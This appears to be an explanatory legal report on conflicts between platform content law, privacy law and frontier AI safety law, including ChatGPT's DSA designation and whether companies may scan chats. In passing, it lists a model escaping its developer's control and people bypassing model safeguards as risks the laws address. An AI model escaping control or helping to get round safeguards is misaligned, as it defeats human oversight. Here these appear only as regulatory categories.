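# Conflicts between platform content law and frontier AI safety obligations

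## Which laws apply to a general-purpose AI model at the same time?

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many different tasks and be built into many products. A company that offers one is subject to several bodies of law at once. Platform content law governs how online services handle illegal or harmful material, and privacy law governs what organisations do with information about people. Since 2025 the European Union and a few US states have also begun to apply rules written for AI models. The strictest of these rules concern frontier models, the most capable models at any given time.

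Legislators wrote these laws to address different concerns, and on some points they push a company in opposite directions. Monitoring conversations and storing them for months makes it easier to catch someone using a model to plan an attack, but privacy law favours collecting little data and deleting it early. A company that must publish how it guards against severe risks also has reasons to keep the details from attackers.

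Suppose a company trains a frontier model and runs a chatbot on it, which the public uses through a website and an app. The chatbot can search the web and stores users' past conversations. The company also sells access to the model to businesses, which build it into help desks and office software. The company has users in Germany, Britain, California and New York. Seven sets of rules apply, or may apply, to this one ordinary product.

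| Law | Regulator | What the regulator supervises here | Maximum fine | Application date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act (DSA) | European Commission for the largest services, national authorities for the rest | Illegal content and risks to society, chiefly in the search function | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | 17 February 2024 |
| UK Online Safety Act (OSA) | Ofcom | Illegal content, and content harmful to children | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | Illegal content duties: March 2025 |
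| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | National data protection authorities | Users' accounts and conversations | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 25 May 2018 |
| UK GDPR | The UK's data protection regulator | The same, for users in the UK | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 1 January 2021 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | European Commission, through its AI Office | The model's documentation and its large-scale risks | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties: 2 August 2025; enforcement: 2 August 2026 |
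| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | Catastrophic risks from frontier models | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | State attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Catastrophic risks from frontier models | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |

The maximum fines bear little relation to the size of the harm each law addresses. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the ceiling is $1.2 billion under the DSA, $800 million under the GDPR and $600 million under the AI Act's rules for models. California, whose statute concerns disasters, can collect $1 million per violation. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In Britain, Ofcom can ask a court to make other companies block a service or stop supplying it, according to *The Online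 Safety Act*, a briefing for Parliament (Woodhouse, 2026).

### Content law

The DSA covers "intermediary services", which carry, store or help people find content that somebody else made. These include internet providers, hosting companies, social networks and search engines. The DSA aims for a safe and trusted online environment in which people keep their fundamental rights, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). The Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's data protection authorities.

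Duties under the DSA depend on a service's type and size. A hosting company must let people report illegal content. An online platform must also handle complaints from users whose posts it removes. The heaviest duties fall on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated. A designated service has four months to start assessing and reducing the "systemic risks" that its design and use create, such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections, public health or fundamental rights. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (VLOSE), but only for retrieval, not conversation, as Stan (2026) reports in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*.

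Britain's OSA applies to search services and "user-to-user" services, where people post or share content that others can see, if they have links with the UK. These services must reduce the risk that criminals use them, and they must remove illegal content. They must act proactively against a list of priority offences, which includes terrorism and child sexual abuse. Services that children are likely to use must also shield them from material such as encouragement of suicide or self-harm. Ofcom issues codes of practice that describe ways to comply, and Woodhouse expects full implementation by mid-2027. A chatbot that only talks privately with one person fits neither category easily, so how far the OSA applies to it depends a good deal on its features.

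### Privacy law

The GDPR protects people's personal data. It binds organisations established in the EU and those elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, so it applies to a Californian company that offers services to people in Germany. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU and has since amended it.

*Personal data* means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This includes a user's email address, and also a prompt in which the user describes a quarrel with a named neighbour, even if the neighbour has never used the chatbot. A conversation with the user's name removed is still personal data if the company can link it to an account.

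Privacy law divides responsibility between a *controller*, which decides why and how to process personal data, and a *processor*, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. When a member of the public uses the chatbot, the AI company is the controller. When a bank builds the same model into its help desk, the bank is normally the controller and the AI company is its processor, bound to follow the bank's instructions. A processor that begins to set its own purposes becomes a controller for that use. If the AI company keeps the bank's customers' prompts to look for misuse of its model, it is arguably pursuing its own purpose and needs its own justification. AI law makes the AI company responsible for managing the model's risks, but privacy law gives the bank control of the conversations in which some of those risks would show up.

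A controller needs a *legal basis* for everything it does with personal data. Article 6 of the GDPR lists six: consent, performance of a contract, a legal obligation, protection of somebody's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interests. The company can store a conversation so the user can return to it later, because its contract with the user calls for that. Checking conversations for fraud would more naturally rest on legitimate interests, which allow processing that is necessary for a lawful aim unless people's rights outweigh that aim.

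*Special category data*, which includes data on health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin and sexual orientation, has stronger protection. Article 9 prohibits processing it unless one of a separate list of exceptions applies, and legitimate interests is not on that list. A user who asks the chatbot about the side effects of his HIV medication has supplied such data, and the company cannot know this until a system has processed the prompt. This problem existed before chatbots. The EDPB (2026) reports that a respondent to the consultation before its guidelines warned that applying Article 9 to data processed only incidentally could hinder the removal of illegal content.

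Two general principles limit how much personal data a company may process and how long it may keep it. Under *data minimisation*, a controller may process only the data that its purpose requires. If a user wants to report an illegal web page that the chatbot has linked to, the company should not routinely require the user's name. The EDPB (2025) took this position in the first version of its guidelines, with an exception for cases where the company cannot judge the report without knowing who sent it. The final version also acknowledges that a company may need to identify people who send reports to prevent abuse. Under *storage limitation*, a controller may keep data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires. If the company stores a conversation only so the user can resume it, that purpose ends when the user closes the account.

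### Laws written for AI models

The EU AI Act distinguishes AI systems from the models they contain, and much of it classifies systems by how dangerous their uses are. The European Commission explains in its FAQ that a model becomes part of a system once somebody adds components such as a user interface. A chatbot is therefore a system, and the model underneath it has its own rules.

The rules for the system are fairly light if it is an ordinary chatbot. Since 2 August 2026 it must tell people that they are dealing with AI, as Xinhua reported in *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Act also bans nine practices outright, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The newest ban takes effect in December 2026 and covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

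The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 53* requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties, unless their models pose "systemic risk". A model poses this risk if its high-impact capabilities could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, on a scale that matters to the whole EU market. The Act presumes such capabilities once training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. The DSA uses the same term for the effects of a service on society, and the company in the example may have to assess both kinds of risk.

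Article 55 of the EU AI Act adds heavier duties for these models. The provider must test the model using state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attacks, and document the tests. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Because the duty to mitigate risks covers use, it extends to what customers do with the model after release. However, the article does not describe how the provider should find out what customers are doing, and it does not mention reading or storing conversations.

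The voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 details how companies can meet their obligations, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signatories may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard exists. Other providers must show the Commission that they have adequate means of complying. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, the Commission must take commitments made in a code into account when it sets a fine, and it can fine providers only for intentional or negligent breaches. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

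The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, changed supervision under the Act from 27 July 2026. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office now has sole responsibility for most systems built on a model from the same corporate group, and its authority extends to AI within designated platforms and search engines. The example company's chatbot and model therefore have the same AI supervisor in the EU, while its privacy supervisor remains a national authority.

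The American state laws are narrower. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European figure, so a model can fall under the strictest European rules and outside California's. SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Examples are expert-level help with biological weapons and a model that escapes its developer's control. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit such risks. The law also requires reports of critical safety incidents and protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach to large developers, with its own registration and reporting system, but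 is not yet binding as of early December 2026.

### Three ways of looking at one conversation

Content law covers what users see, privacy law covers what an organisation does with a person's data, and AI law covers what a model could do. Suppose a user asks the chatbot how to grow a dangerous pathogen, and the chatbot searches the web and replies with a summary and a link. Under the DSA, the issue is whether the linked page is illegal and how well the search service handles such pages in general. Under the GDPR, it is whether the company has a legal basis for keeping the prompt, which employees may read it, and when the company must delete it. Under the AI Act and the state laws, it is whether the model can give a novice real help with pathogens, and whether the developer tested for this and added safeguards.

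Privacy law and AI law differ in approach as well as subject matter. *EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026), a guide for privacy professionals, describes the AI Act as product safety regulation and the GDPR as a law that directly protects fundamental rights. Product safety regulation considers how likely and how large a harm is across a population, and whether a safeguard reduces it at a reasonable cost. Fundamental rights belong to individuals, so evidence that monitoring lowers the chance of a disaster helps the company in any balancing of interests, but does not by itself justify reading the conversation of a particular user who has done nothing suspicious.

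### How the laws rank against one another

EU legislators saw that the laws would overlap and dealt with it briefly. Article 2(4)(g) of the DSA, reproduced by EU Monitor in *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*, leaves EU law on personal data in force. The EU AI Act's *Article 2* does the same, with two exceptions. Article 4a allows the use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias under strict safeguards, and Article 59 allows the reuse of personal data for certain public-interest projects in test environments supervised by regulators. Neither covers the monitoring of live conversations for dangerous use. Because legislators wrote exceptions into the AI Act where they saw a need, it is hard to argue that the Act contains an unwritten one for monitoring.

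Article 2 also preserves the DSA's rules on when intermediary services are liable for their users' illegal content. The DSA chapter containing these rules includes the ban on obliging services to monitor everything they carry. The AI Act has no equally broad clause for the rest of the DSA. For models embedded in designated services, however, a provider that manages its risks properly under the DSA is presumed to have met the corresponding AI Act duties under Recital 118, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, unless significant risks remain that the DSA does not cover. A model's ability to help with weapons could plausibly be such a risk.

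In Britain, the OSA requires services to have particular regard to privacy law whenever they design safety measures, but it does not specify what happens when a measure and a privacy right cannot both have full effect.

A later, more specific law ordinarily prevails over an earlier, more general one, but the "without prejudice" clauses stop this rule from applying to the GDPR. The EDPB's guidelines confirm that the DSA and the GDPR have equal rank and that authorities must interpret them compatibly. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), data processing that the DSA prompts still needs a legal basis under the GDPR and must respect data minimisation.

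Equal rank does not settle how one law should affect the reading of another. In *Without Prejudice to What?*, Markus Wünschelbaum, an adviser at Hamburg's data protection authority writing in a personal capacity, argues that another EU law can affect a GDPR assessment in three ways. It can create a legal obligation, which then serves as the legal basis for processing. The EDPB accepts that the DSA's duty to protect minors can do this, provided the processing is necessary and proportionate. It can supply a value judgement that adds weight to one side when a controller balances interests. Or it can narrow the controller's choice, as the EU's Digital Markets Act does by requiring large "gatekeeper" companies to obtain consent before combining personal data from different services. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights ranks above all these laws, and under it broad purposes cannot justify general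 and indiscriminate collection of data.

Wünschelbaum's standard is strictest where a law itself authorises an interference with privacy, because such a law must define the scope of the interference. Article 55 of the AI Act contains only a general duty to mitigate systemic risks, so it looks weak as a legal obligation to scan conversations. It fits better as the legislature's judgement that these risks are serious, which a company can rely on when it weighs its legitimate interests against its users' rights. This is an inference from his test, and the outcome could change if a court or regulator defined the duty more precisely.

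No ranking exists between the laws of different jurisdictions. A legal obligation counts as a legal basis under the GDPR only if it comes from EU law or the law of a member state. A company therefore cannot rely on a duty under SB 53 alone as its legal basis for processing a German user's conversations.

### Direct conflict, tension and missing permission

People in the industry tend to use the word "conflict" for three different kinds of difficulty, which need different remedies.

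In a *direct conflict*, no course of action satisfies both laws. For example, a developer could be ordered to prove that its image model cannot produce child abuse material by trying to make it do so, in a country where producing such an image is a crime with no exception for testing. Only a change to one of the laws or an official exemption can resolve such a conflict. EU authorities must look for interpretations under which both laws can apply, so direct conflicts should be rarer within the EU than between the EU and the United States.

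Two laws are in *tension* when a company can obey both, but doing so makes it harder to achieve the purpose of one of them. A company that deletes conversations after 30 days to respect storage limitation may comply with every rule and still miss an attack that somebody prepares over six months. The remedy is a better compromise, perhaps a technical one that keeps less data or protects it better.

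A *missing permission* arises when one law calls for an action and no law clearly allows the data processing that the action needs. For example, the AI Act requires a provider to mitigate the risks of its model's use. Scanning conversations for that purpose will pick up users' health data, and no exception in Article 9 of the GDPR clearly covers this. The provider then has to act on its own reading of the law and defend that reading later, possibly before a regulator that had no part in writing the safety duty.

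## When does a chatbot count as a platform or a search engine?

How content law applies to a chatbot depends on what each feature does. One product can be a search engine when it searches the web, a platform when a user publishes something in it for others to find, and neither when it answers from what it learned in training. The EU partly settled the question for ChatGPT in August 2026. The British government was still consulting on it in December.

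### The DSA's categories

The DSA recognises three types of intermediary service. A *mere conduit*, such as an internet provider, carries data. A *caching service* keeps temporary copies to speed up delivery. A *hosting service* stores information that users provide, at their request. An *online platform*, such as a social network, is a hosting service that also makes the information available to a potentially unlimited number of people, at the user's request. A private photo archive is a hosting service but not an online platform.

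Article 3(j), which appears in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)*, defines an online search engine separately from these types. It is an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites on any subject, and returns results "in any format" that contain related information. The drafters did not state which of the three types it belongs to. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that search engines are hosting services, because they store queries to personalise results and because legislators rejected a proposal for a separate category. Scholars have not reached a consensus on the classification.

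Text written by a model does not fit well into any of the legal categories. Hosting concerns information provided by a user, and a chatbot's user provides only the prompt. In a 2023 article discussed by Lorente and Gardhouse, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker and colleagues concluded for this reason that generative models are not hosting services. They cited an EU Court of Justice ruling that a company can lose its status as a host if it stops being neutral, for instance by promoting its users' content. A company whose model writes the text intervenes much more than one that promotes it.

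Lorente and Gardhouse accept this conclusion for the answers but consider the content that users supply separately. ChatGPT stores prompts so that people can return to a conversation, which arguably makes it a host of those prompts. Paying users can also build "custom GPTs", versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and files, and publish them for any registered user to find, which looks like an online platform. Letting users share conversations by link does not make ChatGPT a platform, because it has no public directory of such links, but Meta's chatbot has displayed users' conversations publicly and may count as one. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people in the EU use custom GPTs, so it is unclear whether this feature comes near the threshold of 45 million users.

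### The designation of ChatGPT

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (VLOSE) on 31 August 2026, the first time it had put an AI assistant in the DSA's top tier. Its public reasoning is very short. According to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026), ChatGPT is an AI system that responds to users' prompts, "including by searching the web", and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies as an online search engine. The Commission supervises it with Ireland's media regulator because OpenAI's EU base is in Dublin.

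PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that OpenAI declared 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, compared with 119 million for Microsoft's Bing and 364 million for Google Search. The companies produced these counts themselves, and the Commission publishes them without endorsing the method. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page gives a newer figure of 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026, up from 120.4 million a year earlier.

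The argument for treating a chatbot as a search engine rests mainly on the words "in any format" in the DSA's definition. A summary with links is a format, and the definition does not require a list of pages. Recital 119 of the AI Act supports this reading. It calls for a technology-neutral interpretation of the DSA and gives the example of a chatbot that searches the web and merges the results with its existing knowledge in a single answer. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) points out that the Commission also took a "functional approach" to deciding who counted as the provider when it fined X €120 million in December 2025. Some websites block ChatGPT's crawler, but this matters little because Google does not index everything either.

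There are also reasons to doubt that the DSA's categories fit ChatGPT. The DSA defines a search engine's active users as those who see information it has "indexed", but ChatGPT relies partly on other companies' search services and automatically determines when to search. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU's move* raises the more basic question of whether writing an answer to a prompt can be an intermediary service at all. Legislators set these categories in 2022, before people made much use of generative AI to find information.

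Lorente and Gardhouse would go further than the Commission and treat even answers without a web search as search, arguing that a model's parameters work somewhat like an index. This seems to stretch the definition too far. Article 3(j) requires searches of websites, which a model answering only from its parameters does not perform. The chatbot described in recital 119 also searches the web.

The alternative was to classify ChatGPT as an online platform. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* argues that this would have given OpenAI a "safe harbour", the rule that a company is not liable for illegal material its users upload. Treating ChatGPT as a platform for its own answers would have made them look like somebody else's content. But the label alone could not have exempted OpenAI from liability for them. The exemption covers information that a service transmits or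 stores at a user's request (recital 121 of the adopted text, Council of the EU, 2022). A court would still have had to decide whether a generated answer qualifies, though the label could have set a precedent for that decision.

The designation reportedly covers only retrieval, so the status of the conversation itself is uncertain. In The Next Web's example, a request for the names of the candidates in a local election should come under the DSA, but a discussion with the chatbot about which of them to vote for may not. Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, objected that ChatGPT is "much more than a search engine". She was concerned about emotional dependency and manipulative design, which are risks of the chat and have little to do with search. OpenAI's statement, which appears in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*,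 refers only to "ChatGPT search".

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see a way around this. Article 34 of the DSA requires a designated service to assess risks from its design and its "related systems", which may include the chat function. The Commission has also claimed the power to investigate related systems. However, Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and left out its messaging service, which is a precedent for designating only part of a product.

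ChatGPT is harder to split into separate functions than Snapchat because the same model writes answers with and without web search. A weakness in the model's safety training affects both, so OpenAI could hardly assess the search function properly without testing the model. It is still unclear whether OpenAI must also reduce risks that arise only in conversation, such as a lonely teenager's attachment to the chatbot.

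A chatbot can also come under the DSA because it is built into a platform that the DSA already covers. A Commission source told Agence Europe (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*) that the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, "as Grok is". Grok, xAI's chatbot, is embedded in the social network X, which is already designated as a very large online platform (VLOP). The Commission was therefore able to open an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems in January 2026 without designating Grok. The reasoning about ChatGPT should apply to any standalone assistant with live web search once that function has 45 million monthly users in the EU.

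OpenAI's heavier duties had not yet begun in early December 2026. They apply from four months after the Commission notifies the provider, which the Commission gave as "by January 2027". PPC Land gave the end of December. Some early press reports gave the end of November, which does not fit a four-month period starting on 31 August. Until the heavier duties apply, ChatGPT has only the general duties of a search engine, which is how both the Commission and OpenAI have classified it since 2024.

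### The duties that a search engine does not carry

Designation adds a long list of duties, but several of the DSA's best-known rules bind only hosting services or online platforms.

| DSA duty | Article | Services that carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear terms of use and a contact point | 11–14 | All intermediary services |
| A channel for reporting illegal content | 16 | Hosting services, including platforms |
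| Reasons for removing content or suspending an account | 17 | Hosting services, including platforms |
| Reports to the authorities of suspected crimes that threaten life or safety | 18 | Hosting services, including platforms |
| An internal complaints system | 20 | Online platforms |
| Labels on advertisements | 26 | Online platforms |
| Specific protection for minors | 28 | Online platforms |
| Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | 34–35 | VLOPs and VLOSEs |
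| Independent audits | 37 | VLOPs and VLOSEs |
| A public archive of advertisements | 39 | VLOPs and VLOSEs |
| Access to data for researchers | 40 | VLOPs and VLOSEs |

As a search engine, ChatGPT is subject to some of the DSA's advertising rules but not others. It began showing advertisements to some European users in August 2026, and as a VLOSE it must keep a public archive of them. Article 26 and Article 28, which bans advertising to minors based on profiling, apply to providers of online platforms and therefore not to search engines, although PPC Land lists both among the rules that now matter for ChatGPT. OpenAI must still assess how its service affects minors under Article 34, but it has more freedom to decide how to respond than a platform has under a specific ban.

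If search engines are hosting services, as Lorente and Gardhouse contend, Articles 16 to 18 apply to ChatGPT's search function as well. If custom GPTs are an online platform, the platform rules apply to that feature, whatever the Commission decides about the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI already offers a form for reporting illegal content "pursuant to Article 16". This suggests the company accepts that it hosts some of what its users supply, although it may just be taking a precaution.

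### Britain and the Grok gap

According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a chatbot is outside the OSA if it lets people interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornographic content. A chatbot that fails any of these conditions is covered to some extent. It is a user-to-user service if users can share its output with one another inside the service, talk to it in a group chat, or build their own chatbots and offer them to others. It is a search service if it returns live results from the web. If it can generate pornography, its provider must use effective age checks.

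By this test the OSA covers the main assistants, since ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity can all search the web, but it may not cover what they write. Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, notes that for user-to-user services the duties concern content that another user may encounter, which excludes a private exchange with a chatbot. For search services, they concern results that appear in response to a request "made by the user", and it is unclear whether this includes a search that the chatbot decided to run. Winston Taylor's *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, interprets the search rules more broadly. The Act does not limit search results to copies of third-party material, so a generated summary could count as a search result.

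Winston Taylor identifies a further difficulty that would remain even on the broad reading. Much content is illegal only if somebody produced it with a certain state of mind, such as the intention to encourage a suicide, and a service must judge whether it can reasonably infer that intention. The Act provides that a bot's conduct can amount to an offence but leaves open whose state of mind counts when no human wrote the words.

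The Grok affair made these questions a political problem. People used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent, and Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January 2026. X is a user-to-user service, and Ofcom treats AI-generated images shared there the same way as images made by humans. In early February Ofcom announced that the limits of the Act prevented it from investigating xAI over the standalone Grok app in the same way, since a picture that a user made in the app and kept private had not reached any other user. Ofcom could examine only whether xAI had adequate age checks for pornography. The illegal content duties could therefore apply to one image from a model and not to another, depending on where a user made it and whether others could see it.

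Privacy law had no such boundary. The UK GDPR applies to images of identifiable people wherever a company processes them, and Rei-Anderson mentions reports that the UK's data protection regulator would investigate both X and xAI under it.

Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) reports that the government promised on 16 February 2026 to close the gap quickly. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law at the end of April, inserted section 216A into the OSA. This section allows the Secretary of State to amend the OSA by regulations to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate the OSA's priority offences. It does not bring any chatbot into scope by itself. The regulations may impose illegal content duties on AI providers, extend the duty to report child sexual abuse material to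 AI-generated material, and widen Ofcom's powers. An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, even if that is a tiny part of what it offers. The Secretary of State must report on progress by 31 December 2026.

On 8 December, the government opened a consultation on how to use this power. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), the consultation covers image, video and audio generators as well as tools that act on a user's behalf, and it closes on 26 January 2027. Ministers plan to put regulations before Parliament during 2027. Until those regulations take effect, a chatbot that meets Ofcom's three conditions remains outside the OSA.

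Section 216A covers only illegal material. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) points out that a chatbot can also produce content that is dangerous but lawful, and that a separate Act passed at the same time partly addresses this for children. Section 214A, which that Act added to the OSA, lets ministers restrict children's access to particular services or features.

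Rei-Anderson doubts that a wider scope will be enough. The illegal content duties require a provider to consider how easily, quickly and widely content may spread, and a chatbot's answer to one person does not spread. Regulators might then expect providers to look at individual conversations, which would compromise users' privacy. Ministers could use the consultation to write duties about how chatbots are designed and tested instead, and their choice will determine how far the OSA conflicts with the UK GDPR.

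### Two meanings of systemic risk

OpenAI must assess "systemic risk" under both the DSA and the AI Act. Article 34 of the DSA covers risks in the EU that stem from the design or functioning of a service and its related systems, or from the use that people make of it. The article lists four groups of risk:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including privacy, free expression and the rights of the child;
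- negative effects on civic debate, elections and public security;
- negative effects on public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being, and gender-based violence.

The provider must repeat the assessment every year and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. It must consider, among other things, its recommender systems, moderation, advertising and use of data, and keep the supporting documents for three years, as PPC Land's *Systemic risk* summarises.

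The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, in Article 3(65), covers only risks that are specific to a model's high-impact capabilities. Their effect on the EU market may come from the model's reach or from the harm it can do, and they must be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. The Code of Practice specifies four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and large-scale harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for others, but these four have clearly shaped the work. The Next Web reports that Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now complained to Politico that the guidance gives existential dangers more attention than threats to fundamental rights.

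Article 34 of the DSA also depends on a service's number of users, while Article 55 of the AI Act depends first on the computing power used to train a model. A small model in a popular search engine could therefore fall under Article 34 alone, and a frontier model with few customers could fall under Article 55 alone.

**Sexualised deepfakes** fall mainly under the DSA. When people post such images on X, the platform must assess them as illegal content, as gender-based violence and, where they show children, as a risk to minors. OpenAI must deal with links to sites that host the images in ChatGPT's search function, but the images ChatGPT generates are covered only if the chat is a related system. The AI Act's assessment is less useful here because small image models that run on a home computer can produce such pictures, so the risk is hardly specific to high-impact capabilities, though the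 Commission could point to the reach of a widely used model. EU lawmakers separately banned systems that generate the images.

The DSA explicitly covers election misinformation. If ChatGPT searches for a polling date and gives thousands of people the wrong one, OpenAI must assess this as a risk to the electoral process, even if nobody intended it. Such an innocent mistake would not normally count under the AI Act. The Code focuses on models that can manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour at scale, for example by running thousands of personalised conversations for a political campaign. If the campaign does this through its own software built on the model, without any designated service, only the AI Act's assessment covers it.

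Help with a biological weapon falls mostly under the AI Act. The developer tests whether the model could give a novice or a trained scientist substantial help, including after someone has bypassed its safeguards. One successful user may be enough to cause a disaster, so the number of ordinary users matters little. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act covers public security and public health, and OpenAI would have to consider whether its search function leads people to dangerous protocols. But the individual pages may be lawful scientific papers, and the danger may lie in the model's ability to combine them and correct a user's mistakes. Business customers whose own products are outside the designation can also use that ability.

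### When one assessment counts for both laws

Under recital 118 of the AI Act, a company that properly manages risk under the DSA can be presumed to meet the "corresponding obligations" for an embedded model. This presumption is meant to stop companies from doing the same work twice.

This gives a company like OpenAI only limited help. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law, but the Court of Justice has held that they cannot justify a departure from its binding articles. Article 55 refers to codes of practice and harmonised standards as ways to show compliance, but does not mention the DSA. The presumption also covers only "corresponding" obligations. The DSA has no counterpart to the duties to protect a model against theft, report serious incidents to the AI Office or keep technical documentation for it, so those duties still apply in full.

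The presumption also applies only as far as the model is embedded in the designated service. OpenAI sells businesses access to its models, and a DSA assessment of ChatGPT's search function contains little about what happens in those businesses' products. Similarly, when a search engine uses another company's model, its assessment may cover its own service well but cannot fulfil the developer's duties regarding other customers of the model. If the designation covers only retrieval, ordinary ChatGPT conversations may also fall outside the presumption. OpenAI's first DSA risk assessment is not due until around the turn of the year, but the AI Act's duties for new models have applied since August 2025.

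Recital 118 could save the most work in the election misinformation case, because both laws may require OpenAI to examine how the same answers mislead voters. Deepfakes involve little duplicated work, because the AI Act's assessment barely covers them. Biological weapons probably fall under the recital's exception for significant risks that the DSA does not cover, so OpenAI needs a full assessment under Article 55 of the AI Act.

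A company that follows the AI Act's Code of Practice is not presumed to comply with the DSA. Under the DSA's recital 104, even following one of the DSA's own codes may count as a suitable measure against a risk but does not in itself establish compliance. OpenAI can still use the same evidence for both laws, such as tests of how often users get around the model's safeguards. It will have to present that evidence in two files, one about the service and its European users and the other about the model wherever it runs.

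## May a company scan conversations for dangerous use?

In the EU, a company may usually scan conversations for dangerous use if it keeps the scanning narrow and can justify it. No EU law requires an AI company to scan its users' conversations, but under several rules it should know how people misuse its model. The GDPR requires it to justify any personal data it uses to find this out.

Companies usually scan conversations with a *safety classifier*, an automated system that checks prompts or outputs for signs of dangerous or forbidden use. Some also look for patterns across many conversations or accounts, which requires stored data.

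### What the rules expect a company to notice

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models comes closest to requiring monitoring. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to keep gathering information about a model's risks after release. The suggested methods include user feedback, incident reports, searches of public forums and privacy-preserving logging of inputs and outputs. The chapter also lists monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs as an example of a safeguard. Signatories can choose among these methods, so the Code does not commit them to checking every conversation. However, a company that knew nothing about how people used its model would struggle to show that its safeguards worked.

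Article 35 of the DSA requires the largest services to reduce their systemic risks, and lists better content moderation as one way to do so. But harm to privacy is also a systemic risk they must assess, so a search engine that tackled illegal content by reading everything its users typed would create a new risk. The EDPB's final guidelines on the DSA and the GDPR, adopted on 17 September 2026, note that collecting less data can help reduce systemic risk.

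Britain goes further for some services. Ofcom's codes recommend that certain file-sharing and social services use *hash matching*, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with those of known child abuse images. The OSA does not let the codes recommend such technology for content that users communicate privately. The illegal content duties also barely apply to a chatbot's private answers, so the codes put little pressure on AI companies to scan chats.

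The main limit on what lawmakers can demand is Article 8 of the DSA, which bars the EU and member states from imposing a general obligation on intermediary services to monitor what they transmit or store, or to look for signs of illegal activity. Article 8 binds lawmakers and authorities and leaves companies free to monitor voluntarily. Under Article 7, a service does not lose its exemption from liability solely because it looks for illegal content in good faith.

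Authorities can still order specific monitoring. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek* (2019), the EU Court of Justice allowed a national court to order Facebook to remove copies of a defamatory post, including versions with equivalent wording, as long as Facebook did not have to assess the legality of each one itself. A classifier for biological weapons is very different because it has no known text to match and must judge the meaning of every conversation.

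If ChatGPT counts as a host of the prompts it stores, as Lorente and Gardhouse argue, Article 8 of the Digital Services Act prevents any EU country from ordering OpenAI to scan them all. Otherwise, users have to rely on the Charter of Fundamental Rights and privacy law for protection against such an order.

### Why voluntary detection rests on legitimate interests

A company that scans voluntarily cannot claim that the law obliges it to. Consent would not work well either, since a person planning an attack could refuse. The contract with the user is a doubtful basis because the chatbot can answer most questions without checking whether the user is dangerous. In the first version of its guidelines, the EDPB concluded that legitimate interests were the most suitable legal basis for voluntary searches for illegal content.

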